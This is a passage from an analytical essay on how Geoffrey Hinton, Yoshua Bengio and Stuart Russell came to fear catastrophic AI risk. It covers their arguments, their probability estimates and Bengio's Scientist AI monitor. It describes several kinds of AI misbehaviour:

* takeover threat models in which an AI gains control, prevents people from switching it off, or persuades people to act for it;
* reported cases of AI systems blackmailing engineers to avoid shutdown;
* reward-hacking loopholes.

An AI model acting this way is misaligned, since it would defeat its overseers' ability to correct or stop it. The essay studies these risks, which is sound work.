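5. Digital networks don't have this problem. Many copies of one network can look at different data, and share what each has learned by averaging the changes to their weights.

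The averaging in the fifth step is simple enough to do by hand. Suppose there are two copies of a network, and a certain weight is 0.50 in both. One copy reads French novels, which push the weight up by 0.04. The other reads chemistry papers, which push it down by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51 and continue. With $n$ copies, the shared update to a weight is

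$$\Delta w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta w_i,$$

and the same goes for every other weight in the network. Afterwards the copies are identical again, and each has been influenced by text that it never saw. In the WNYC Studios interview Hinton explained why people can't do this. His brain is wired differently from the interviewer's, so a list of the connection strengths in one would be no use to the other.

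Hinton puts the number of connections in ChatGPT at about one trillion. If each weight change takes up 16 bits, one round of sharing moves 16 trillion bits. By a rough calculation, a person would need about 13,000 years to say that much at 39 bits a second, the figure Bengio quoted for human conversation. Many of those bits are redundant, so the comparison overstates the machine's advantage. But even if only one bit in a thousand mattered, the person would need 13 years.

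The second half of the argument is about backpropagation, which corrects each weight by calculating how much the final error would change if that weight changed slightly. This calculation requires an exact description of what every layer did. A digital machine has that description, but an analog chip full of unknown oddities doesn't, so it needs some other procedure. Hinton had spent a long time looking for one. He wrote in his abstract that backpropagation "scales much better" than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. He concluded that big digital networks probably learn far better than brains do, and that they might soon be much cleverer than people.

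Hinton told Lambert that the human brain has about 100 trillion connections, of which at least ten trillion store knowledge. ChatGPT has about a hundredth as many connections as a brain. Yet at a conference in May 2023, Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he said that such models know perhaps a thousand times as much as a person. Taken literally, these figures imply that each connection in the machine holds 100,000 times as much knowledge as one in the brain, or 10,000 times as much if we count only the ten trillion that store knowledge.

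I doubt anyone should take it that literally, Hinton included, because nobody has a unit for how much a person knows.

 

A more serious objection is that a language model is trained on far more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, so how much it knows depends on how much text it was given as well as how well it learns. Children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount of language. The figures are therefore only weak evidence that backpropagation is a better learning procedure than the brain's. The copying argument is stronger because it holds even if a machine learns less from each example than a person would.

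### Why 2023?

Researchers could already have copied a digital network and averaged the copies' weight changes in 1986, when Hinton and his colleagues published their paper on backpropagation, but the copies would have had little knowledge to share. According to a University of Toronto report of a 2023 talk, Hinton's two reasons for sounding the alarm were this copying advantage and the rapid progress of large language models such as ChatGPT and Google's PaLM. He thought these models were starting to do commonsense reasoning, which for decades had been the standard example of what neural networks could not do.

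The argument's most disputed premise comes from watching the models. When Lambert asked for the strongest argument against his position, Hinton said it all depends on "whether you think that when ChatGPT says something, it understands what it's saying". He thinks it does, because predicting the next word well requires more than knowing which words tend to follow which. For example, it is easier to finish a sentence about a picnic in the rain if you know what rain does to sandwiches. "To do auto-complete properly, you have to understand how the world works," he told Rothman.

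If Hinton is wrong about this, the copies are sharing something less than understanding, and his case for the capability claim is much weaker, but there may still be something to fear. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of language models, annotated the transcript of one of Hinton's television interviews with his disagreements. But in *What was 60 Minutes thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?*, Marcus also wrote that if his own view was correct, Hinton was wrong about some of the science but right about what was at stake. Hinton has maintained his position. In the abstract for a later talk, MIT CSAIL's *Living with Alien Beings*, he called it a "crazy idea" that language models are just "stochastic parrots", systems that string likely words together without any grasp of what they mean.

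### The email to Roger Grosse

In February 2023 Hinton emailed Roger Grosse, a younger AI researcher at the University of Toronto. Grosse told Lambert that Hinton wrote that he was concerned about the rate of progress and thought "we had a good chance of ending humanity in the next 20 years". The two then talked, and Hinton says the conversation encouraged him to leave Google and speak out.

By Grosse's own account, the email already expressed Hinton's worry, which suggests that Grosse did not persuade him of it. Their conversation seems to have affected what Hinton did about his belief, which is no reason to discount the belief. It may also have made him more confident or given him new arguments, but nobody has published what they said to each other.

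Hinton had reached a very pessimistic view before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so he must have been reacting to ChatGPT, PaLM and their predecessors.

Hinton was much milder in public at first. In an interview CBS broadcast on 25 March, while he was still at Google, the interviewer asked if he shared the concern that a system far smarter than people could be massively dangerous. "I do a bit," Hinton said, then talked about Vladimir Putin and autonomous weapons. Asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, he laughed and said the chance was between naught and 100 per cent, before settling on "not inconceivable". The forum user who transcribed the exchange reasonably inferred that Hinton seemed more worried about bad actors than about AI escaping control, and that he might or might not put the risk above 1%. If Grosse remembered the email correctly, Hinton had been far more pessimistic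 in private a month earlier.

Leaving Google made it easier for Hinton to speak about the risk, but he did not leave purely in protest. "I left Google at the end of April of 2023 because I was old," he told interviewers from the University of Edinburgh in June 2024, adding that he used the opportunity to warn people. (Lambert dates the resignation to 31 March, which may be when Hinton gave notice.) He said he concentrated on the existential threat because people already recognised the other dangers, while many dismissed this one as science fiction. He therefore emphasised extinction in interviews partly because of what he thought the public needed to hear.

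### What he may have heard from others

Hinton habitually works things out alone. In the Edinburgh interview he recalled that his doctoral supervisor, Christopher Longuet-Higgins, used to say that "reading rots the mind" and that one should work out how to solve a problem before looking up whether somebody already has. Hinton said this suited him. As a student he proved a theorem about an early kind of neural network and wrote it up as his intended first paper. When people pointed out that papers have references, he went to find some and discovered that a textbook by Nils Nilsson already contained a proof of his theorem.

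That story shows Hinton can independently arrive at an idea already in a book. But he said in the same interview that he seldom reads the original literature in neuroscience, because he talks to his friend Terry Sejnowski, "who's read everything". Someone who learns this way can pick up an argument without reading the book it came from, and may not remember where he got it.

Hinton had chances to hear the arguments about AI risk. In a talk at the Royal Society in 2015, Bostrom complained that people fall into two camps, one that thinks the problem is probably hopeless and one that thinks it will solve itself. Hinton told him later that day that he was "in the camp that is hopeless", apparently echoing Bostrom's phrase. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist in 2023, had been Hinton's student, but Hinton doesn't link his change of mind to Sutskever in any of these interviews. Elon Musk talked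 to Hinton about machines outsmarting people, but apparently only in the spring or early summer of 2023, too late to explain the February email. The only early source Hinton names is Alan Turing, who suggested in 1951 that machines would at some stage take control.

In the WNYC Studios interview, Hinton called himself "a latecomer to worrying about the risks" and said that other people had talked about them much more than he had.

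Of Hinton's arguments, the one about subgoals seems most likely to be borrowed. He argues that an effective AI will need subgoals, just as someone travelling to America must first get to an airport. It will soon notice that getting more control helps with almost everything, and it may conclude that it is best to stop people from interfering. He argues that cutting it off from the physical world wouldn't help, because it could persuade people to act for it.

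Bostrom's version, as Khatchadourian summarised it in 2015, starts with an AI that has a harmless objective, such as winning a game. It might still develop "instrumental goals", such as gathering resources, inventing technology or making sure nobody can turn it off. This is the same argument as Hinton's with a different example. Their comparisons from nature are also similar. Bostrom points to what happened to gorillas once people came along, and Hinton to what happened to Neanderthals.

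Hinton combines Bostrom's various instrumental goals into one, control. He also has a separate argument for self-preservation. He said in Edinburgh that anyone who builds a real robot will have to build in some wish not to injure itself, and he called that the start of a "slippery path" to the robot having desires of its own. In Bostrom's argument, a system can pursue survival without anybody having built that in. Hinton's argument sounds like an engineer's and may well be his own.

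The copying argument also has a precedent in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom imagined a vast number of copies of one AI regularly pooling everything any of them had learned. Hinton added a reason to expect this of neural networks in particular, along with experience from years of trying to make the analog alternative work.

Whether Hinton borrowed the subgoal argument doesn't matter much, because the argument is short and a listener can check most of its steps without help. It is mild evidence if he reinvented it, since that shows it comes naturally to someone who thinks about goal-seeking machines, and also if he heard it from Bostrom, since that shows a very good scientist examined it and found no flaw. His views on how networks learn deserve more weight, because few listeners could check those for themselves.

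### More than 50 per cent, or 10 to 20

In June 2024 METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, published a recorded question-and-answer session with Hinton. He said that he thought the existential risk was more than 50%, but that he didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. He gave 10 to 20% as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

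Hinton has given both his own estimate and one adjusted for other people's views, which people rarely do. The adjustment is large. A probability of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, while 20% is 1 to 4 and 10% is 1 to 9, so moving from the first figure to the others meant dividing his odds by at least four, and by at least nine for the lower end. Six months later, he told the Nobel interviewer that he was "very good at ignoring what other people say", but he was talking about research ideas, and he evidently treats the risk of extinction differently.

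Hinton's wording leaves some doubt about whether he believes the lower figure. He may have moved towards his friends' views, as he should if he thinks they are about as well placed to judge as he is. Or he may still believe the higher figure and think the lower one is what he can decently say in public. The phrase "I actually think" points to the second reading, and other remarks also fit the higher figure better. In May 2023 he told Lambert that his intuition was "we're toast", though he also said he wasn't confident about any of his conclusions. Two weeks before METR published its recording, he told the Edinburgh interviewers that keeping superintelligent beings under control was "improbable, but maybe possible".

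The lower figure spread more widely. In December 2024 newspapers reported that Hinton saw a 10 to 20% chance of human extinction within three decades, in a story that Currier (2024) reposted. If someone lists the estimates of several prominent researchers and gives Hinton's as 15%, some of the others on the list will be among the "everybody I know" whose opinions already lowered his number. The list then counts their opinions twice and hides how far Hinton's own reading of the evidence differs from theirs.

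Hinton's higher figure, 50%, is the better one to combine with other witnesses' estimates because it leaves out other people's opinions. However, he gave no time frame for it, whereas the newspaper figure covers thirty years, so part of the gap between the two might come from that difference. His own estimate can also still depend on other people's arguments, including the subgoal argument if he got it from Bostrom.

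Lists of such estimates still gave both of his figures in the autumn of 2026. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*, an undated summary of one of his later talks, reports that he put the chance of catastrophe within 20 years at 20%. It also reports that he cited AI systems that tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down, a kind of evidence he did not have in 2023.

### The mother and the baby

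For some time, Hinton had no remedy. "I don't know what to do about it or which way to run," he said in Cambridge in May 2023. Shortly afterwards, he suggested to Lambert that people might keep AI dependent on them.

By the end of 2025 he was proposing nearly the reverse, that people stop trying to dominate a more intelligent system and instead try to build one that cares more about them than about itself. "We are the babies, and the AI is the mother," he said in the TMTPost interview *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*. He expected the heads of technology companies to dislike the idea because they assume that people must stay in charge.

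One objection is that a superintelligent system could rewrite its own code to stop caring about people. Hinton answers that most human mothers would refuse to switch off their maternal instinct, even if it made life easier, because they know their child would suffer (Zhao, 2025). In general, an agent judges a proposed change to its aims by its current aims, so a system that truly cared about people would want to go on caring.

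That seems right, but the same reasoning applies to a badly built system. If it cares about the wrong thing, it will want to keep caring about that too. So the proposal makes it even more important to get the aims right at the start, and Hinton himself holds that nobody knows how to do this. He said in the Nobel interview that evolution had to put "a lot of work" into giving babies that power over their mothers. Engineers would need to know what that work involved before they could copy the result.

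The proposal is more helpful as evidence of where Hinton's ideas come from. When a reporter asked him about control in 2015, he gave the mother and baby as the one exception he could think of. He used the example again in 2024, and by 2025 he had made it the basis of his plan. Whatever he took from others, he has been thinking about this idea for at least ten years.

### Claim by claim

Hinton reached the *timing claim* on his own, by watching the language models improve. His surprise is informative because he had decades of experience of what neural networks could not do. But ChatGPT was available to everybody, and other researchers who changed their minds that winter were looking at the same thing. If Hinton overestimated how close the models were to human ability because they were fluent, the others could have made the same mistake.

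The *capability claim* rests mainly on Hinton's own reasoning. His work on analog hardware led him to the claim, and he knows backpropagation as well as anyone. The claim depends on the premise that language models understand what they say, which other experts deny. Years earlier, Bostrom had published the idea that copies of an AI could pool their knowledge, so Hinton's contribution is a specialist's judgement that this idea applies to the networks people are building.

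The evidence that Hinton reached the *control claim* independently is mixed. By 2015 he had a general doubt that people could control things smarter than themselves, but the source of that doubt is unknown. He probably took at least some of the subgoal argument from others, because it closely matches the earlier literature and he had many opportunities to hear it. His confidence that nobody has a solution also depends partly on other people's work, because, as he says himself, he came late to the subject.

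The *catastrophe claim* combines a fear of misuse with a fear of takeover. Hinton's fear of misuse goes back at least to the conversation with Bostrom, where he raised it himself, and it looks like his own political judgement. His fear of a takeover follows from combining the capability and control claims, so it is only as independent as they are. The figure of more than 50% is his own overall estimate, and the only clear effect of other people's opinions was to lower it.

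## Yoshua Bengio

Bengio heard the argument for catastrophic AI risk for about ten years before he acted on it. One of his students pressed him on it, a foundation paid for his group to study it, and he read Stuart Russell's book about it before it was published. He then changed his mind over a few months in the winter and spring of 2023. He has written and spoken about the change so much that it is easier to separate what he saw for himself from what he took from other people than it is with Hinton.

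### A student's emails

David Krueger came to the University of Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree, with Bengio as one of his supervisors. He had learned about deep learning from Hinton's online course, and he already feared that it might end in human extinction. Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to worry, but found that "nobody was really thinking about it".

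That changed after Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and the press covered it. Krueger describes what followed in his memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*. Bengio attributed the worry to people reading too much science fiction. He went on Radio-Canada to downplay the danger, then sent the broadcast to his group's mailing list, along with an article criticising an open letter on AI safety from the Future of Life Institute. Krueger replied to the list, and the discussion grew to 66 replies, 21 of them his and 11 Bengio's.

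Krueger has reprinted the email that started it, in which he quoted a research document that accompanied the open letter. The passage explained why a system that picks the best actions for finishing a task would avoid being switched off. Bengio made the same argument, about instrumental subgoals, in his FAQ of June 2023. He had almost certainly read the argument about eight years earlier, in this email from his own student.

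Krueger most vividly remembers Bengio arguing in those months that whales have bigger brains than people and are not superintelligent. The argument has some merit. If size alone doesn't make an animal intelligent, it may not make a network intelligent either, in which case nobody needs to worry until someone has the missing ideas. But the argument seems strange in retrospect, because Bengio was shaken in 2023 by how much size alone had achieved.

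Krueger's account shows him to have been right, which is a reason for some caution about the details. But Bengio confirmed the outline in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from the autumn of 2023. He said that Krueger had been very concerned about these questions and that he himself "didn't really pay too much attention to this".

Lambert reported that in a 2017 TED talk Bengio asked his audience to "set aside your fears" and told them that machines were still very far from mastering the world as well as a two-year-old does. Yet in July of that year Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes, recommended $2.4 million over four years for AI safety research at his institute, including $1.6 million for Bengio and his co-investigators. Open Philanthropy's *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms* (2017)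 records "significant overlap" between his perspective on AI safety and the foundation's, although some of the foundation's advisers had reservations about his research plan. One of the foundation's aims was to have more people who knew both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI.

Some people took the grant as a sign that Bengio had changed his mind about AI risk. In a forum thread of the time, *MILA gets a grant for AI safety research*, one commenter had found him dismissive three years earlier and thought a Future of Life Institute conference had changed his mind. Another said that Krueger had played a significant role. These were passing remarks by people guessing at his reasons, and Bengio's own account describes no such change in 2017. He wrote in August 2023 that in those years he thought it good that some people studied AI safety, but was "quite content" to carry on trying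 to make machines reason. That would explain how he could give the talk and take the grant without expecting a catastrophe himself.

### The August essay

Bengio described what happened next most fully in his August 2023 essay on the psychology of changing one's mind about AI. Russell's *Human Compatible* had made him more aware that a machine's aims might differ from its makers' intentions, but he still believed that AI research was on a good course.

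He gave several reasons for this. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away and expected society to benefit greatly long before then. He also supposed that a machine so far in the future would work quite differently from existing ones, which made it hard to design safety measures for it.

Everything on the list depends on human-level AI being far off. If it is close, the benefits don't come long before the danger, and the dangerous machine will probably look a lot like the machines people already have. Nothing on the list disputes what Russell said about aims, so Bengio only had to change his mind about how far off human-level AI was for the book to become urgent.

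ChatGPT changed Bengio's view. He first looked for its failures, but after a month or two he concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language and could more or less pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to be mistaken for a person. He told Lambert that he had not expected this for decades. He was most struck that the improvement had come from more data and more powerful computers, seemingly without a new scientific idea.

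He thought that the systems still lacked *system 2*, a term from psychology for slow, deliberate reasoning. (System 1 recognises a friend across the street. System 2 works out how to seat nine dinner guests when two of them aren't speaking.) GPT-4 was clearly better at it than ChatGPT had been. Here Bengio also knew something that most people didn't, because for over two years he had been working on a new way to train large networks that might supply the missing ability. Taking the essay and the June FAQ together, his reasoning seems to have been this:

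1. Scale, without new principles, had brought machines much further than he expected.
2. The main thing they still lacked was deliberate reasoning.
3. He had a promising way to supply it, and several other groups were working on the same problem.
4. If one of these methods worked, people could add it to the big networks they already had.
5. So human-level AI might be only a few years away.

The third step is Bengio's own contribution, and Hinton's argument has nothing like it. It rests on Bengio's opinion of his own unfinished work, which researchers tend to judge favourably. But his judgement about which gap would close soon looks fairly good. By October 2025 companies had built models that could carry out "long chains of reasoning", according to Slashdot's *A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction*, a summary of an interview he gave to the *Wall Street Journal*.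 That doesn't establish whether his own method contributed to the progress.

Bengio drew more on other people in the rest of the essay. He pointed to Hinton's lecture for the capability claim. He then described his decision to sign the pause letter and his worry that someone could cheaply adapt an innocuous language model for malicious ends. He came to his reading in AI safety and his conclusion about control only after that. The conclusion concerned *agents*, systems that pursue goals by acting instead of only answering questions.

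### Five to twenty years

By August, Bengio put human-level AI 5 to 20 years away "with 90% confidence". He gave his earlier estimate as decades to centuries in the essay and 20 to 100 years in the FAQ, and on The New Yorker Radio Hour he said that researchers like him had expected human-level intelligence "maybe in 50 years". In June he had given the same 5 to 20 years as a 95% range, but for superhuman intelligence, which ought to take at least as long. These figures are clearly rough, but they still show how far his view moved.

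Suppose the old range of 20 to 100 years was also a 90% range, with the other 10% split evenly between its two ends. Then he used to give human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving within 20 years, or odds of 1 to 19. If the new range leaves 5% at each end too, the chance within 20 years is now 95%, or odds of 19 to 1. To get from one to the other he had to multiply his odds by

$$19 \times 19 = 361.$$

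A fault report from Ruth, the footbridge engineer, had a likelihood ratio of 3. Shifting anyone's belief that far would take more than five such reports, all from engineers who had inspected the bridge independently. Did a chatbot and two years of promising research really provide that much evidence?

Bengio's old figure may never have been a serious estimate. In an interview recorded in April 2026, he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had been "hiding behind the belief" that the danger was far in the future. If he had never examined that belief closely, ChatGPT may have changed his mind more easily than the arithmetic implies.

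The new figure also seems too confident, given what Bengio wrote in his own FAQ. He imagined a sceptic who says that AI researchers keep climbing what looks like the last mountain, only to see another one behind it. Bengio replied "Very true", and added that there might be a major obstacle nobody had seen yet, "Or maybe not". That answer is sensible, but someone who believes it should find it hard to give a wait of more than 20 years only a one in twenty chance, or one in forty on the June figure.

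None of this does much harm to the timing claim, which asks only for years or a few decades. Halve his confidence and the claim still stands. (His range runs from 2028 to 2043, so it is also too early to score.)

Other people's opinions may have influenced Bengio's estimate, though his main reasons were his own. He told TIME that he and Hinton had reached much the same view "without talking to each other", and the magazine reported that they had separately arrived at 5 to 20 years. But Hinton had given similar figures on television in March, three months before Bengio published his range, so Bengio could have heard them first. The figures could also be similar because people who are unsure tend to pick round numbers. In the FAQ, Bengio also cited his own poll of AI researchers to support his view of the coming decade.

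In July 2023, Bengio told a US Senate subcommittee that "us three", meaning himself, Hinton and LeCun, had revised their estimates of when machines would reach human levels of broad competence (Bengio, 2023, *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio*). If he was right about LeCun, who did not share the others' alarm, then a shorter timeline alarms only people who already find an argument for the danger convincing.

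### New evidence or a borrowed view

Bengio's friends and critics can explain his change of view in different ways. He may have examined the argument years earlier, set it aside because he thought the danger was remote, and then seen new evidence that it wasn't. Or he may have been persuaded, during a frightening winter, by a student, a funder and many acquaintances who already believed the argument.

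If new evidence changed Bengio's mind, he should have changed it soon after the evidence appeared, whatever the people around him were doing. He should also have revised his expected date for human-level AI before the rest of his view. If he adopted the view from the people around him, he should have done so when his contact with them was closest, and he should have adopted the rest of their outlook as well.

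The timing of his change is strong evidence for the first story. By 2019 he already had Krueger's emails, the grant and Russell's book, but he carried on much as before for another three years. He then changed his position within months of ChatGPT's release. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, his April 2023 post explaining why he had signed the pause letter, Bengio wrote that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. At that time he already knew the argument but had not seen ChatGPT.

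He didn't adopt the whole outlook either. In the same post he said he disagreed with much of what people had written in the name of *longtermism*, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in our decisions now. He thought risks become more uncertain the further off they are, and that people should not neglect the more tangible harm to those alive today.

But that post is also the best evidence that he borrowed part of his argument. In April, he described the harm that people could do with AI, through bad intentions or a failure to understand the consequences, as "very dangerous –and likely". He said only that there was no guarantee nobody would build a machine that acts against human goals. By late May he had published a long essay on that danger. GPT-4 came out before both pieces, so it can't explain the difference. Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model pursue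 goals and set its own subgoals, may explain some of it, since he mentions it often. His reading in AI safety probably explains more. In June he told Lambert that AI safety research had shown that self-preservation becomes a goal even if nobody asks for it.

The timing of Bengio's alarm seems to have come from the evidence, but much of its content came from other people's arguments. In the interview with Obsolete he described his reasoning as "one plus one equals two". His premises were that people don't know how to make AI safe and that it may come in five years. Russell's book had begun to teach him the first, and he had concluded the second from ChatGPT and his own research. Anyone who has already counted Russell's argument should not count the first premise again at full weight.

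The earlier exposure may also have shaped how Bengio interpreted ChatGPT. A researcher who had never met Krueger or read Russell might have seen only good news in a machine that could suddenly talk. We can't test this in Bengio's case, but it would be wrong to treat his reaction as independent of the ten years of argument that came before it.

### How well he checked

Someone who adopts an argument can still add weight to it by checking it, and Bengio had an unusual reason to look for mistakes in this one: if it was right, the research he had spent his career on was dangerous. In the June FAQ he wrote that he would "really like to be convinced that we need not worry". He told Wiblin that he had hoped somebody would have a reassuring answer, and that he had talked to people who thought everything would be fine. They helped him understand the arguments better but did not reassure him.

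He also had some evidence of his own about controlling AI, from work on *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries things out and receives a numerical reward for doing well, according to a rule called a reward function. A robot that earns a point for each piece of litter it picks up may discover that it can earn more by tipping the bin over first. Bengio told Lambert that "the whole experience in deep learning" was that it is very hard to write a reward function that does exactly what you want, because the system finds loopholes. LeCun, by contrast, thought that a suitable objective would keep AI from acting malignly.

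That experience supports one step of the argument, that a trained system can pursue something other than what its makers meant. It doesn't show that a superhuman system would resist correction or seize resources. Bengio relied on the same literature as everyone else for those steps. He read it critically but did not test the argument on a superhuman machine.

Bengio told Obsolete that five or ten years earlier he might have said "we'll just build them so that they will do what we want". Russell's book persuaded him that this was harder than it sounded. His doubts about control therefore began about four years before he became alarmed, which is another reason to date the claims separately.

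Bengio thanked Krueger, his former student, and fourteen others at the end of the August essay. According to Krueger, he also initiated the statement on extinction that Bengio and Hinton signed in May 2023. Someone counting names on that statement would find both Krueger and Bengio, but couldn't tell from the list that Krueger had been trying to persuade Bengio since 2013.

### His grandchild and his career

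In the August essay, Bengio wrote that he often thought about his 20-month-old grandchild. He said he could not rationally reject the possibility of catastrophe, though on some days he wished he could brush such thoughts away. He also wrote that cognitive biases most likely still affected his own thinking, and he asked people on both sides of the debate to look for the emotions behind their certainty.

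By 2026 Bengio had a more definite theory of why he had overlooked the risk for years. He told Wiblin that "you want to feel good about your work", and that money had nothing to do with it. In his account, reason alone was too weak to overcome this desire, and another emotion, love for his children, made him face the risk after ChatGPT came out.

Bengio's candid admission makes his testimony harder to weigh. If his earlier optimism was partly wishful, his reassurances in 2017 deserve less weight than they seemed to at the time. But since he says a strong feeling biased his judgement for years, listeners have reason to ask whether another one is biasing it now.

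Love for his children might have made Bengio look properly at an argument he had been avoiding, which would make his testimony more reliable, or it might have made a small chance of disaster seem large, which would make it less reliable. His conduct fits the first possibility somewhat better, because he went looking for counterarguments and has kept saying that he may be wrong. Wiblin was uneasy about explaining people's views psychologically, since people (once including Bengio) also accuse the worriers of having read too much science fiction. Bengio agreed that one has to answer the other side's arguments one by one.

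He also said that even a 1% chance that everyone dies would be unacceptable to him. In the August essay he made a similar point with a story about two physicists, Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, who in 1939 were considering whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi put the chance at about 10% and thought the conservative thing was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio thinks scientists should be as cautious as Fermi in their claims but still take precautions, as Szilard wanted to.

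That policy is reasonable, but it limits the value of his warning as evidence. A person who would sound the alarm at a 1% risk would also sound it at 50%. From Bengio's change of research direction and his Senate testimony, we can infer that he takes the danger seriously, but very little about whether he thinks it is likely. He told Obsolete that human extinction was a "hopefully, unlikely event" and that he preferred to talk about loss of control, since people could lose control of a system that did much less damage.

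### LawZero and the Scientist AI

Bengio told TIME in 2023 that he planned to shift his work towards technical research on AI safety. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit, to do this research. Its main project is what he calls a *Scientist AI*.

An ordinary language model learns first to imitate what people write, and then to produce answers that people rate highly. Bengio believes that both kinds of training can give a system goals that nobody chose. A system may pick up people's goals by imitating them, and training it to get high ratings may teach it to flatter or deceive. The Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true, and would have no preference about the answer.

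Bengio (2025) proposed in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution* that such a system could act as a guard for other systems. The guard needs to make good predictions but doesn't need goals. For example, if an AI agent managing a hospital's computers tries to delete some old files, the Scientist AI first estimates the probability that the deletion will harm somebody. If the estimate is 2% and the hospital's limit is 0.01%, the guard blocks the deletion.

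Bengio had this idea soon after he became alarmed about AI. In the June 2023 FAQ he was "quite confident" that people could build superhuman systems that answered questions safely, if they were willing to do without agency. He also saw that someone could easily turn such a system into an agent by writing a program that asked it how to achieve a goal and then carried out the answers, as Auto-GPT had done with ChatGPT. So when Bengio said in 2023 that nobody knew how to control AI, he was talking about agents, and he already had a possible safer alternative in mind.

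By April 2026 he was proposing to build the agent himself. He told Wiblin that one could use the honest predictor to estimate the probability that an action would achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and then choose actions based on those estimates. He believed that the mathematics behind the predictor's safety could be extended to such an agent, guaranteeing, under stated conditions, that it would almost never do something bad of its own accord.

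This work has made him more hopeful. In January he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. Three months earlier he had told the *Wall Street Journal* that his concerns about existential risk had not diminished. The two statements are compatible, since a method can work in theory while the companies building the most powerful systems use a different one. LawZero had raised about $35 million by the spring, but a system to rival the leading ones would cost billions. Critics quoted in the introduction to the Wiblin interview doubted that the approach would work as well in practice and thought it might come too late.

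In 2023 Bengio expected human-level AI soon, partly because he was confident in an unfinished method of his own for making machines reason. His main reason for hope in 2026 was also confidence in his own unfinished work, this time on a method for making machines honest. He had not yet published the mathematics at the time of the Wiblin interview. Until others have checked it, his optimism is weak evidence that the method works, because inventors are usually optimistic even about methods that turn out to fail.

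Bengio now most fears that a small group will use AI to build a worldwide dictatorship. He thinks this is probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent such an accident. A guarantee about the AI's aims would not stop its owners from using it to rule, or stop someone who wanted AI to replace humanity from removing the safeguards.

### His testimony on each claim

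Bengio's view on timing is largely independent of Hinton's. Both reacted to the same chatbots and could have misjudged them in the same way, but Bengio also drew on his research on reasoning, a different line of work from Hinton's. His 90% range deserves less trust than his broader judgement that human-level AI might be decades away at most.

Bengio adds less evidence about AI capability. He credited Hinton with the explanation of why digital minds would surpass human ones, and he gave no separate argument of comparable weight. He is well qualified to check Hinton's explanation because he has trained large networks for much of his career. His agreement therefore makes an error in Hinton's reasoning less likely, but he did not arrive at that reasoning independently.

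Bengio got the control claim mostly from Russell, Krueger and the AI safety literature. He tested it against his own experience of reward functions and against the views of colleagues who disagreed. He also had good reason to hope it was wrong, which makes him a useful checker of an argument that others made. Since 2026 he has qualified the claim. He now thinks he knows roughly how to build an agent that keeps to its instructions, though he still doesn't trust the methods in use.

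Bengio fears catastrophe from both the misuse of AI and a takeover by machines. His concern about misuse looks more like his own, because he put it first in April 2023, before his writing turned to rogue machines, and he had been working on the social effects of AI since at least the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI in 2017 and 2018. His fear of a takeover depends on the borrowed control argument. For both risks, his testimony is much better evidence that a catastrophe is possible than it is for any particular probability, since by his own standard one chance in a hundred would have been enough to make him speak.

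## Stuart Russell, Douglas Hofstadter and Roger Grosse

Bengio took much of his worry about control from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, so it matters where Russell got it. Russell was already alarmed roughly ten years before ChatGPT existed, which makes him a useful comparison with the two Turing laureates. Douglas Hofstadter spoke out in the same months as Hinton and Bengio but feared something else. Roger Grosse, the colleague Hinton emailed in February 2023, had accepted the argument long before he felt any urgency about it.

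### Russell's question and his answer

In 1995 Russell and Peter Norvig published *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the field's standard textbook. In its final section, "What If We Do Succeed?", they pointed to good and bad outcomes but reached no firm conclusions, as Russell recalls in *Human Compatible* (2019). By the third edition in 2010, he writes, many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be bad, but most of them were outside AI research. By 2013 he had decided that the question belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important one facing humanity.

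Russell gave a talk in Dulwich, in south London, that November. In 2014 he joined the physicist Stephen Hawking in saying that success in creating AI would be "the biggest event in human history" and perhaps the last. He returned to the remark in *The Biggest Event in Human History*, one of his BBC Reith Lectures. *Of Myths and Moonshine*, a short piece he wrote in 2014, alludes in its title to a story he often tells. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as moonshine. Leo Szilard read the report the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

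Russell takes the story as a warning against relying on experts who say that a breakthrough is far away, but he didn't claim to know that it was close. When *Human Compatible* came out, he told Danny Fortson of the London *Times* that superintelligent machines would arrive in his children's lifetime, meaning the next 70 or 80 years, and added that he was probably wrong. In slides for a talk called *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*, he imagined aliens emailing humanity that they would land in a few decades and getting an out-of-office reply.

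Russell raised the alarm while Hinton and Bengio carried on working, although they had once expected human-level AI about as late as he did. So his view can't have come from being overly impressed by a fluent chatbot, a mistake Hinton and Bengio might both have made. He was also rather critical of AI's achievements. In the Aventine podcast interview *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*, he said that some image-recognition programs had scored just as well when researchers showed them only the border of a picture, without the object in it.

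### The taxi to the airport

Engineers normally build an AI system by giving it a fixed objective and letting it find the best way to achieve it. Russell calls this the *standard model* and thinks it is a mistake. He told Fortson that he and Norvig "got it all wrong" in their own textbook, which takes the same approach. He explained the problem to Aventine using the example of a taxi ride.

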